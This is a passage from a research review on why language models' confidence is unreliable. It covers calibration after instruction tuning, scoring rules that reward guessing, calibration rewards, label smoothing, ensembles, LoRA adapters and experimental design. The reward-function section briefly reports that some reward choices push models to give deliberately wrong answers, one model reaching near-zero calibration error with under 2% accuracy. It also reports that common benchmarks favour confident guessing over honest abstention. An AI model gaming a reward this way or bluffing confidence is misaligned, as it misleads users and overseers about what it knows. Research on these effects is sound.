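The paper reports the effect of instruction tuning as a 3.7% gain in accuracy and a 13.1% increase in ECE, with another 2.74% of ECE from the chat template. These are percentage points. In relative terms, instruction tuning roughly tripled ECE. The average also hides large differences: without the template, ECE rose by 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 32 points for Gemma 3 4B. With the template, Gemma 3 4B had an accuracy of 58% and an ECE of 0.42, which is what complete certainty about every answer would produce. (The paper describes its ECE as covering all four options, but complete certainty would then give only about 0.21, so the reported values appear to cover the chosen answer alone.)

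These results seem to conflict with the milder effect of supervised fine-tuning on Mistral, partly because "instruction-tuned" here refers to the chat versions that developers released, which have usually been trained on preferences or rewards as well as supervised examples. The 13.1 points therefore measure the combined effect of all these stages. The two studies also measured different things, the probabilities of option letters in one and agreement between sampled answers in the other.

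Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examines the separate training stages in four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Overconfidence on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 points between the supervised and preference stages (95% interval 8.4 to 10.1), which agrees with the Mistral comparison. However, the four training recipes overlap, and the preference stage again changed the data as well as the objective.

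Supervised fine-tuning can also harm calibration, although it uses a proper loss. In *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025) fine-tuned models on three instruction datasets and tested them on MMLU. Llama 3 8B had an ECE of 0.113 after training on Alpaca and 0.038 after training on OpenHermes. The objective was the same, so the difference must come from the data. Huang and colleagues point out that the instruction data and the exam questions come from different distributions. Cross-entropy favours the right probabilities on the instruction data, which does not guarantee calibration on the exam questions.

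Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite two proposed ways in which preference training could worsen calibration. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often give high scores to confident-sounding responses whether or not they are right. Xiao and colleagues blame "preference collapse", in which a model concentrates its probability on the preferred response at the expense of other valid ones.

The chat template also affects a model's confidence when it is asked to rate an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the models identical answers, either as the assistant's own response or as part of the user's message. The models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer appeared as the assistant's, depending on how confidence was measured. Presenting it as the user's lowered average ECE by 10 to 26 points without retraining. This improves only the model's confidence ratings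 for finished answers, not the probabilities with which it generates them.

These findings are hard to extend to the largest commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, reviewed the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any of them. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 did show how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affected calibration.

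### Scoring that rewards guessing

Calibration and truthfulness are separate goals, and a well-calibrated base model still produces false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a lower bound on how often it does so:

error rate ≥ 2 · m − |V| / |E| − δ

Here m is the misclassification rate when the model's probabilities are used to separate valid statements from random errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements, and δ measures one kind of miscalibration. Birthdays illustrate the bound because they follow no pattern, and each person has 364 false birthdays for every true one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids these errors, but its δ is large because its output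 no longer matches the distribution of its training text.

Post-training could teach a model to express uncertainty, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common benchmarks discourage this. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, compared with 0 for abstaining. A model that guesses when unsure therefore ranks above one that knows the same facts but abstains, so developers who select or train models for these scores favour guessing.

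Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target t in the question and penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). Answering with a probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. An answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of −0.2, so the model should abstain, while one that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses a penalty of 4, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80%. It applies the rule to commercial systems without telling them, so it measures their usual tendency to abstain and not their ability to follow instructions.

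*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes of an equivalent rule that the incentive doesn't give a model knowledge of its own chance of success. Moon's experiments suggest that small open models have trouble even when they receive that information. Moon tested 12 versions of the four models on factual questions. The models responded to the permission to abstain but hardly at all to the threshold, t. With t = 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 points.

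Moon then gave the models a candidate answer, its probability of being right and the threshold, and asked them whether to give the answer. On a scale where 1 means a sharp switch at the threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the models averaged 0.04. A model that responds gradually to the threshold would also score well below 1 (about 0.2 in one of Moon's examples), but 0.04 is lower still.

Larger models do respond somewhat to the rule. Moon cites a later case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more often as t rose. All four still scored less at t = 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by always abstaining. Stating the scoring rule in a prompt therefore doesn't produce the behaviour the rule rewards, although training on such rules might.

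### Rewards that include calibration

One training method makes the model state its confidence and rewards it for being accurate about it. In reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), which Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, a model gives an answer and a confidence q. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes the reward as

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². In the opening example, A with a stated confidence of 0.7 earns 0.49 on average. Claiming certainty earns only 0.40, and giving B with a confidence of 0.3 earns 0.09. The model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true chance.

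This reward is closely related to the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives rewards for stated confidence by averaging a threshold rule over many thresholds t. Suppose a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and the model answers whenever its stated confidence q is above t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives q − q²/2 for a right answer and −q²/2 for a wrong one, which is half the RLCR reward. Because this reward covers every threshold, a model can't do well by learning a single fixed tendency to abstain.

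A logarithmic penalty in place of the squared error would still be proper for q, but it could reward a deliberate error more than an honest attempt. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.31 even with an honest confidence, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0. Removing the correctness term also rewards deliberate errors. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that Qwen3 4B, a model that can reason before answering, had an ECE below 0.01 but an accuracy below 2% after training on mathematics with the Brier score as its reward.

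RLCR calibrates the confidence a model states, but not the probabilities with which it chooses its answers. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the reward favours the answer most likely to be right. In the opening example, a perfectly trained model would always answer A and correctly state a confidence of 0.7. But all its samples would agree, so its semantic confidence would be 1, and agreement between samples would be useless as a measure of uncertainty. *RL-ARC* (2026) applies the same kind of reward to reasoning models and also uses the confidence they state while reasoning.

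Another approach needs no correct answers for training. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had models generate ten responses to each question, ranked the responses by the model's confidence in the final answer, and trained the models to prefer the more confident ones. They compared this with RLHF using an existing reward model. The Qwen model in the table had already been trained on outputs from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model.

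| Model | Problems | ECE before | ECE after RLHF | ECE after self-feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | MultiArith | 0.208 | 0.232 | 0.184 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.429 | 0.512 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 2 2B | MultiArith | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.078 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GSM8K | 0.122 | 0.178 | 0.125 |

RLHF raised ECE in all four comparisons, but it also lowered accuracy. For Qwen on GSM8K, accuracy fell by 6.9 points and ECE rose by 8.4, so lower accuracy could explain most of the increase. For Gemma on MultiArith, accuracy fell by only 0.3 points while ECE rose by 5.3, which is better evidence that confidence increased.

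Self-feedback made little difference to calibration on these problems, except for a modest improvement for Qwen on MultiArith. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, it reduced Gemma's ECE from 0.16 to 0.05 with one training algorithm and raised it to 0.19 with another. Mixed results are to be expected because training rewards confidence whether or not the response is correct, so it reinforces wrong responses when the model is most confident in them.

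### Label smoothing

Label smoothing counteracts overconfidence during supervised training by changing the targets. It lowers the correct token's target probability from 1 to 1 − β + β/K and raises every other token's from 0 to β/K, where K is the vocabulary size. With β = 0.1 and a large vocabulary, if an answer is right 70% of the time, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of about 0.63. Label smoothing therefore favours probabilities that are too low. This helps if training would otherwise make the model overconfident, but it worsens calibration if the model is already underconfident.

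Huang and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with and without label smoothing. The table shows ECE on MMLU, first without smoothing and then with smoothing at β = 0.1.

| Model | Alpaca | Tulu 3 | OpenHermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.134 → 0.094 | 0.096 → 0.028 | 0.071 → 0.014 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.113 → 0.073 | 0.050 → 0.012 | 0.038 → 0.016 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.343 → 0.125 | 0.341 → 0.020 | 0.353 → 0.016 |

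Expected calibration error fell in every case, and accuracy changed by at most about one point. The benefit was much smaller for the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. Huang and colleagues prove that a small output vector combined with a large vocabulary limits how concentrated a model's predictions can be, and argue that such models have less overconfidence to correct.

### Temperature scaling and new domains

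Temperature scaling corrects a finished model's confidence without changing its answers or accuracy. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, tested how well the correction transfers to a different domain. They measured ECE on multiple-choice questions for four preference-trained models, choosing the temperature on either similar questions or Alpaca's general instructions. The last column shows their own method, CALM, also trained on Alpaca.

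| Model | No correction | Temperature, similar questions | Temperature, shifted | CALM, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 0.178 | 0.022 | 0.251 | 0.105 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.095 | 0.038 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.061 | 0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.335 | 0.056 | 0.274 | 0.082 |

On similar questions, temperature scaling reduced the average ECE to 0.04. Under the shift, the average was 0.17 with or without it, because scaling helped two models and harmed the other two. The overconfidence that remains after training evidently differs between domains, so no single temperature removes it in all of them.

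CALM fine-tunes the model on correct answers while adjusting the scale and offset of each token's logit to increase the entropy of predictions on held-out inputs. CALM gave the lowest ECE under the shift for three of the four models. Mistral's accuracy fell from 59.8% to 51.6%, although Jin and colleagues describe the method as preserving accuracy. Results also varied more between training runs for Llama and Mistral than for the other two models.

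Label smoothing failed in another of their tests, where they trained models on PopQA and measured calibration over meanings on TriviaQA. The average error was 0.65, compared with 0.085 for the uncorrected models and 0.067 for CALM. One model's error was 1.00, which is possible only if it is completely certain and always wrong. Training must have damaged the answers, so this result is weak evidence of how label smoothing affects the confidence of a working model. Label smoothing worked well in Huang and colleagues' experiments, which also involved a shift, from instructions to exam questions.

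Moon found a similar problem with a threshold applied outside the model. Moon recalibrated the models' judgements of their own answers and kept only the answers whose estimated chance of being right exceeded t. When the recalibration data came from TriviaQA and the test questions from PopQA, this method scored worse at t = 0.75 than letting the models abstain.

A proper loss favours the right probabilities only on the distribution that supplies the training examples. Suppose half the training questions are easy, with 90% of answers right, and half are hard, with 50% right. A model that can't tell them apart minimises its loss by giving every answer a confidence of 0.7, and it is calibrated on the mixture. If users ask only hard questions, the model is overconfident by 0.2. Nakkiran and colleagues show that to be calibrated on each part separately, the model must also be able to recognise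 which part a question belongs to.

Their theory strictly applies only when the test questions come from the training distribution. They suggest that pre-training data are broad enough for base models to behave as if trained on the four test datasets. They expect TruthfulQA to be an exception because its questions target common misconceptions. A base model can repeat a popular myth as often as its training text does and still be confidently wrong.

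## Does it matter how many parameters a model has and which ones are trained?

Some explanations of unreliable uncertainty refer to how a model uses its parameters, but "parameter usage" has no settled definition. It can mean at least four things, which researchers can measure separately:

- the total number of parameters in the model
- the share trained for a task, which can be as low as 0.05% (6 million out of 13 billion in one experiment below)
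- the share active on an input, which is about a tenth in some models that use only part of the network for each token
- the variety of predictions that results from varying the parameters, for example between training runs

The number of parameters and the variety of predictions can change independently. Five fine-tuned copies of a network have five times as many parameters as the original, but if all five make the same predictions, they add no variety.

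### Many parameter settings fit the same data

Suppose a sentiment classifier has two features, the word "superb" and an exclamation mark, each with the value 1 if present and −1 if absent. Its logit for "positive" is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features and w₁ and w₂ their weights. If the two features always occur together in training, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give identical predictions there and so have the same training loss. On a new review that contains "superb" but no exclamation mark, the three pairs of weights give "positive" probabilities of 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12 respectively.

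D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently elsewhere. They distinguish this from cases where the training data favour a shortcut. If the exclamation mark predicted the label better than "superb" did, the best-fitting model would rely on it, and models from every training run would tend to make the same mistake.

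The distinction determines whether an ensemble can help. The three classifiers above disagree about the new review, so their mutual information is about 0.3 bits, compared with zero on the training data. If all three had learned the same shortcut, they would agree and the review would look like the training data.

### One hundred runs of BERT

The best-known demonstration of underspecification in NLP is *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned the same pre-trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. They tested each resulting model on MNLI and on HANS, the set of inference examples designed to expose shortcuts.

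| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| HANS, subject and object swapped | 0% | 66.2% |
| HANS, extra phrase such as "by the manager" | 4% | 76% |
| HANS, passive sentences | 0% | 4% |

The last three rows cover examples in which the hypothesis reuses words from the premise but doesn't follow from it. On two of them, accuracy varied widely between runs, and the MNLI scores gave almost no sign of this. Disagreement between runs could have flagged many of these examples as unfamiliar. On passive sentences, however, nearly every run gave the same wrong answer, so disagreement would not have revealed the problem. All the runs shared the same training data and pre-trained weights, so the experiment can't show which caused the shared failure.

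The runs also shared many errors on familiar data. All 100 mislabelled the same 526 of the 9,815 MNLI examples, about a third of an average run's mistakes. McCoy and colleagues note that some of these examples are arguably labelled wrong.

### Why an ensemble can agree too much

Suppose each member of an ensemble predicts a number, with errors that average zero and have variance s, and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The sample variance of the predictions is the average, over all pairs of members, of half the squared difference between them. Its expected value is therefore

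½(s + s − 2rs) = s(1 − r)

Raising r from 0.2 to 0.9 cuts the expected disagreement from 0.8s to 0.1s, however many members the ensemble has. The error variance of the average prediction of M members is s(1 + (M − 1)r) / M, so for five members it rises from 0.36s to 0.92s. Judged by its members' disagreement, the ensemble appears eight times more certain, even though the error variance of its average has more than doubled.

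If r is the same for every input, expected disagreement is proportional to s, so it ranks inputs correctly even when r is high. The ranking can fail when members share more of their errors on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose s is 1 and r is 0.2 on familiar text, while s is 4 and r is 0.9 on unfamiliar text. Expected disagreement is then 0.8 on the familiar text and 0.4 on the unfamiliar text, where errors are larger.

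Fine-tuning several copies of one pre-trained model could easily produce such correlations. According to *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model* (2022), the parameters usually stay close to their pre-trained values, and ensembling the copies improves performance only marginally. But a small gain on familiar data doesn't show that the copies would agree on unfamiliar data. Pairs of the 100 BERTs agreed on 93.1% of MNLI labels on average, yet the models' accuracy on some HANS examples differed greatly.

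Fine-tuned copies of a model also do not always reach similar solutions. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites a finding by Juneja and colleagues that the BERTs that did well on HANS examples with overlapping words lie in separate basins from those that failed. Basins are regions of parameter settings with low loss, with higher-loss settings between them.

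### How much variety shared training removes

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* measures the cost of shared training directly. The paper trained small models that predict text one byte at a time. Some pairs trained separately throughout, while others shared the first part of training and then continued on the same remaining data in different orders. It measures disagreement by how much pooling the members' predictions lowers the loss below that of an average member. The share of disagreement lost is approximately

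0.857 · (b / T)^0.445

where b / T is the fraction of training that the members share. Sharing half of the training removes about 63% of the disagreement, and extrapolating to 90% gives a loss of about 82%.

Sharing a training history seems to reduce an ensemble's variety far more than sharing only the random initial weights. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained 300-million-parameter language models from scratch and found that varying either the initial weights or the data order gave most of the benefit of an ensemble.

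*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* tested a penalty for agreement between ensemble members. The penalty increased disagreement at every model size, but it also raised the individual models' loss, which largely cancelled the gain. More disagreement is useful only if it reveals errors the models would have made anyway.

*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) reports that, in ensembles of ten fine-tuned models, randomness in training contributed more to epistemic uncertainty than resampling the training data did. The paper suggests that adding members may therefore reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. These results apply to uncertainty from fine-tuning. If every member starts from the same pre-trained model, the ensemble does not measure how much the predictions would change after a different pre-training run.

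Training from scratch avoids this limitation but gives up the benefits of pre-training. In *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP*, Ulmer, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2022) also tested ensembles of LSTMs trained from scratch in English, Danish and Finnish. Compared with a single LSTM, the ensemble raised the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text from 0.88 to 0.92 in English, 0.50 to 0.60 in Danish and 0.63 to 0.67 in Finnish. BERT with DDU, a density score, reached 0.88 in English, 0.86 in Danish and 0.61 in Finnish, so the ensemble did better in English and Finnish but much worse in Danish.

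The Danish results differ when the aim is to predict errors on individual words. The rank correlation between uncertainty and loss fell from 0.56 on news to 0.25 on tweets for BERT with DDU, but barely changed for the LSTM ensemble (0.44 and 0.45). In Finnish, the correlation fell by about a third for both models, so the advantage of training from scratch is not consistent.

Ulmer and colleagues found low mutual information in the example sentences they examined and suggest that much of the uncertainty is aleatoric. Under the formula s(1 − r), mutual information could also be low because the models lacked knowledge but made similar errors.

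### Training a small share of the parameters

Storing several complete copies of a large language model is expensive. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) avoid this by keeping the original weight matrix W fixed and training only a correction:

W′ = W + αBA

B and A are narrow matrices, and α is a fixed scale. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and columns, a rank-8 correction has 80,000 trainable numbers instead of 25 million. Each member of an ensemble can then have its own adapter while sharing the rest of the model.

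In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) trained ensembles of LoRA adapters for LLaMA 13B on multiple-choice questions. Most ensembles had five adapters, each with 6 million parameters. The researchers compared them with ensembles in which they trained only the output-layer rows for the answer letters.

| Questions | Training examples | Accuracy, adapters | Accuracy, output layer | ECE, adapters | ECE, output layer |
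|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 8,741 | 0.83 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,957 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| ARC Easy | 2,249 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 397 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| MMLU, science and maths | 411 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The number of trained parameters doesn't determine calibration by itself. The adapters were all the same size, yet their expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.06 to 0.40. The worst results came from the two datasets with about 400 training examples, which were repeated 20 times during training. Overfitting is a likely cause, although the questions also differed in difficulty.

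Training only the output layer gave a lower ECE on four of the six sets, but accuracy was much lower on all of them. Wang and colleagues conclude that these ensembles underfit the data. The comparison changes both the number of trained parameters and their location, so it doesn't show which matters. Varying the adapters' rank is a better test of the effect of number, because the adapters stay in the same place. *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports that calibration can worsen when the rank is too high and recommends a low rank unless accuracy has stopped improving.

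Ensembles of adapters usually had higher accuracy and lower ECE than single adapters. Using dropout on one adapter to imitate an ensemble helped only slightly. Strong regularisation that kept the adapters close to the pre-trained model could remove the benefit of ensembling, as one would expect if their errors became more correlated.

Adapter ensembles improved calibration on subjects they hadn't trained on, but in two of the comparisons no method detected questions on these subjects much better than chance (AUROC around 0.5 or lower). Accuracy on these questions rose during training, so Wang and colleagues suspect that models can't detect unfamiliar questions they have learned to answer. If so, the low AUROC may do little harm.

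Bayesian methods treat the adapter's values as uncertain instead of training several adapters. The Laplace approximation, for example, places a Gaussian distribution around the trained values. If the total training loss near a trained value θ̂ rises as c(θ − θ̂)²/2, the variance for that parameter is 1/c, so the values that the data determine least precisely vary most. *LoRA-Ensemble* compared its method with Bayes-LoRA, which uses this approximation, on sentiment classification. The ensemble did better on accuracy, F1, log-loss and the Brier score, while Bayes-LoRA had a marginally lower ECE. The comparison used a single familiar dataset, so it doesn't show how either method behaves on unfamiliar text.

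Both approaches leave most of the model fixed. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty*, pairs of models that continued training all their parameters from the same checkpoint disagreed two to four times as much as pairs of adapters. Even adapters with a rank of half the model's width produced less than half the disagreement of full training. The good results for adapter ensembles on classification are consistent with this, because they came from comparisons with other fine-tuned models. Adapters can represent some uncertainty about how to perform a task while missing most of the uncertainty about what the model learned in pre-training.

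### Larger models

A base model's total size has little effect on its calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that small base models were about as well calibrated over meanings as large ones. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* reports a similar result for next-token prediction on recent web text. ECE was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points for ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5, it was 0.76 points lower with 72 billion parameters than with 0.5 billion, but going from 14 to 72 billion made no clear difference.

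Even a real improvement in ECE may be due to higher accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the more accurate a model is, the less its average confidence can exceed its accuracy. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE of 0.4 if it is right 60% of the time and 0.1 if it is right 90% of the time. A larger model could therefore have a much lower ECE without being any better at assigning lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Comparing models of different sizes at equal accuracy, and measuring discrimination as well as ECE, would help separate these effects.

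Model width may matter independently of total size, as Huang and colleagues argue for label smoothing in small Llama models. Width usually grows with size, so comparing models within a family can't separate their effects.

Size also affects how much of the models' error shows up as disagreement within an ensemble. The Pythia models all trained on 300 billion tokens. As separately trained models grew from 14 to 405 million parameters, their disagreement fell by 37%, while their estimated reducible loss fell by 56%. Disagreement therefore accounted for 8% of the reducible loss in the smallest models and 12% in the largest. These percentages depend on an uncertain estimate of the irreducible loss, but they suggest that separately trained models share most of their reducible error.

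Ensemble members disagreed more on specialised text such as chess games and chemical formulas, so their disagreement is of some use in detecting unfamiliar inputs. However, splitting a fixed number of parameters among two or three models usually gave a higher loss than training one larger model. The gap narrowed as size increased, and on specialised text some ensembles did better than the single model.

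Larger models don't always vary less between training runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After allowing for chance variation from the finite test set, the standard deviation of the error rate was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. The paper treats this as an instability of fine-tuning. The Pythia comparison concerns separate pre-training runs on far more text, so the two results don't conflict.

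### Active and removed parameters

A mixture-of-experts model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and activates only a few for each token. There is little evidence on how this affects uncertainty. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty* includes one such model in its calibration test, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 3 billion of its 30.5 billion parameters for each token. Its next-token ECE was 0.74 percentage points, within the range of 0.63 to 0.91 for five ordinary Qwen3 models. This result doesn't suggest that sparse activation harms calibration on ordinary text, but one model is too few to rule out an effect, especially on unfamiliar inputs.

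Pruning permanently removes parameters from a model. *Diverse Lottery Tickets* proposes building an ensemble from different pruned subnetworks of one pre-trained model to make its members' predictions more varied. This doesn't show whether pruning a single model makes its confidence less reliable. Distillation trains a small model to reproduce a larger model's outputs, so it changes the training targets as well as the size. If the distilled model is less well calibrated than the larger one, either change could be responsible.

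## How can experiments separate these causes?

Comparing finished models can show which one has more reliable uncertainty, but not why. Suppose one chat model has an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08 and another has 0.20. If they differ in architecture, training data, size and training objective, the gap combines the effects of all four differences and any interactions between them. That one gap isn't enough to separate four effects, and a third model would probably differ from the first two in all four ways as well.

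Researchers who train their own models can have the same problem. Ulmer and colleagues compared LSTMs with BERT, but architecture and pre-training changed together because the datasets were too small to train a transformer from scratch. Each of their three languages also had its own task, so a difference between Danish and Finnish could come from the language or the task.

The table lists one experiment for each candidate cause. Each experiment changes the suspected cause and holds constant the factors that usually change with it.

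| Candidate cause | What to vary | What to hold fixed | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language data | How reliably a shortcut predicts the label in training | Sentences, model, training method | Confident errors are equally common at every level of reliability |
| Ambiguous tasks | Number of valid answers or readings | Topic, length, format, model | Uncertainty scores detect errors equally well on clear and ambiguous questions |
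| Free-form output | One fixed word per answer, or free wording | Questions, model, marking rule | Uncertainty scores detect errors equally well with both formats |
| Architecture | LSTM or transformer | Training text, size, objective | Both are equally reliable on unfamiliar inputs |
| Learned representations | Fine-tune the whole encoder, or only the output layer | Pre-trained encoder, task data, detector | The encoder's vectors reveal unfamiliar inputs equally well |
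| Training objective | Cross-entropy, or a reward for correct answers | Starting checkpoint, questions, number of updates | Confidence exceeds accuracy by the same amount |
| Parameter usage | Number of trained parameters, through the rank of the adapters | Base model, adapter positions, data | Calibration and disagreement between runs stay the same |

A result in the last column counts against a cause only if the experiment was precise enough to detect an effect. If the estimated effect on ECE is zero, a 95% interval of ±0.01 makes a large effect unlikely, but an interval of ±0.10 is too wide to rule one out.

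### A design with 60 models

Changing one thing at a time can miss causes that work together. To separate architecture from pre-training, a study could train a model for every combination of:

- two architectures, an LSTM and a transformer with about the same number of parameters
- two starting points, random weights and pre-training on the same text for both architectures
- three training sets, with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labelled examples, each containing the smaller ones
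- five random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples

This makes 2 × 2 × 3 × 5 = 60 models. The design includes training set size because Ulmer and colleagues found that uncertainty estimates on unfamiliar text could get worse as the training set grew.

The task could be to sort news articles into five topics. Researchers then test each model on new articles on the same topics, forum posts on the same topics (a background shift), and news articles on five other topics (a semantic shift). The first two tests measure accuracy and calibration. The third measures only whether uncertainty rises, because none of the five labels is right. The researchers choose the learning rate and other settings on familiar validation data, with the same number of attempts for each combination.

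The experiment should also vary the random seed used for pre-training. If all five transformers start from one pre-trained network, their results don't show how much a different pre-training run would have changed the outcome. Five pre-training runs for each architecture would solve this, and each pre-trained network could be reused for all three training sets.

The next table contains invented results for one training-set size. Each figure is the AUROC for detecting new topics, averaged over five seeds.

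| Architecture | Random weights | Pre-trained | Gain from pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.27 |

Pre-training improves the transformer by 0.27 and the LSTM by 0.15. The difference between these gains, 0.12, is the interaction between architecture and pre-training. Comparing the architectures within each column gives the same number, because the transformer is 0.02 worse than the LSTM without pre-training and 0.10 better with it.

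The transformer architecture helps here only when it is pre-trained. In the full table, the gap of 0.25 between the LSTM trained from scratch and the pre-trained transformer consists of 0.15 from pre-training an LSTM, −0.02 from changing the architecture without pre-training, and 0.12 from the interaction between the two changes. A study that compared only those two models might have credited the gap to the architecture.

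Interactions are harder to measure than simple differences. If AUROC varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03, the average of five seeds has a standard error of 0.013. The difference of differences combines four such averages, so its standard error is twice as large, and its 95% interval is about ±0.06. An interaction of 0.12 would be clearly distinguishable from zero, but one of 0.05 could be due to chance.

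Whether an interaction appears also depends on the scale used to measure error. If pre-training cuts one model's error rate from 40% to 20% and another's from 10% to 5%, the first rate falls by 20 percentage points and the second by 5, but both halve. Researchers should decide which scale matters before they see the results.

### Edited inputs and related checkpoints

Minimally edited inputs change one property of a text and leave the rest alone, as in the question triplets of Goloburda and colleagues. They also make comparisons more precise. Suppose a model's confidence varies between sentences with a standard deviation s, and its confidence in a sentence and in the edited version has a correlation r. The variance of the difference within a pair is

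2s²(1 − r)

If the model's confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sentences and a correlation of 0.8 between the original and edited sentences in each pair, the average change in confidence over 100 pairs has a standard error of 0.013. The difference in average confidence between two unrelated sets of 100 sentences would have a standard error of 0.028. The experiment also needs a control group of equally small edits that don't change the property being tested, because any edit might make a sentence less natural and so lower the model's confidence.

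Checkpoints from one training lineage share an architecture and pre-training data, but a new training stage usually changes both the data and the objective, as in Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral versions. A cleaner experiment would train two copies of one checkpoint on the same questions for the same number of updates, one with cross-entropy on the right answers and the other with a reward for correct answers. If only the second became overconfident, a difference in data couldn't explain it.

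This design can also test explanations of why a stage does harm. Nakkiran and colleagues found better calibration in models that could easily predict their own answers. If that ability keeps a model calibrated, calibration should worsen at the checkpoints where the ability declines, and not before.

### Artificial languages

Nobody knows the true probability of the next word in natural text. In an artificial language, a program generates every sentence from fixed rules, so the probabilities are known exactly. Suppose "the" is followed by "cat" 70% of the time and by "dog" 30% of the time, and a trained model predicts 90% and 10%. Its excess loss is

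0.7 log₂(0.7 / 0.9) + 0.3 log₂(0.3 / 0.1) = 0.22 bits

This is the model's epistemic uncertainty as Tomov and colleagues define it, and researchers don't have to estimate the true distribution from Wikipedia counts to get it. They can also make a word rarer, give it a second meaning or introduce a shortcut without changing anything else.

Experiments on unfamiliar inputs need more care, because the training data may not determine the right answer. Suppose a program produces many languages. In half of them, the verb agrees with the first noun in the sentence, and in the other half with the nearest noun. The training sentences contain only one noun, so they fit both rules, and no model can learn from them which rule applies to test sentences with two nouns. Across all the languages, a model that always chooses one rule with a confidence of 0.99 is right half the time, so the calibrated confidence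 is 0.5. Training different architectures on these languages would show which ones produce high confidence in one rule even though the data fit both.

Experiments with artificial languages can show that a mechanism is sufficient to cause a failure, or that a method fails even in favourable conditions. They can't show how much of the failure on natural text the mechanism explains, because the designers choose how common the shortcuts, rare words and ambiguities are. A mechanism that has no effect with a 50-word vocabulary and one grammar might also matter with a 100,000-token vocabulary and a web-sized training set. Artificial languages are therefore most useful for producing specific predictions that researchers can then test on edited natural sentences.

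### Readable text with exact probabilities

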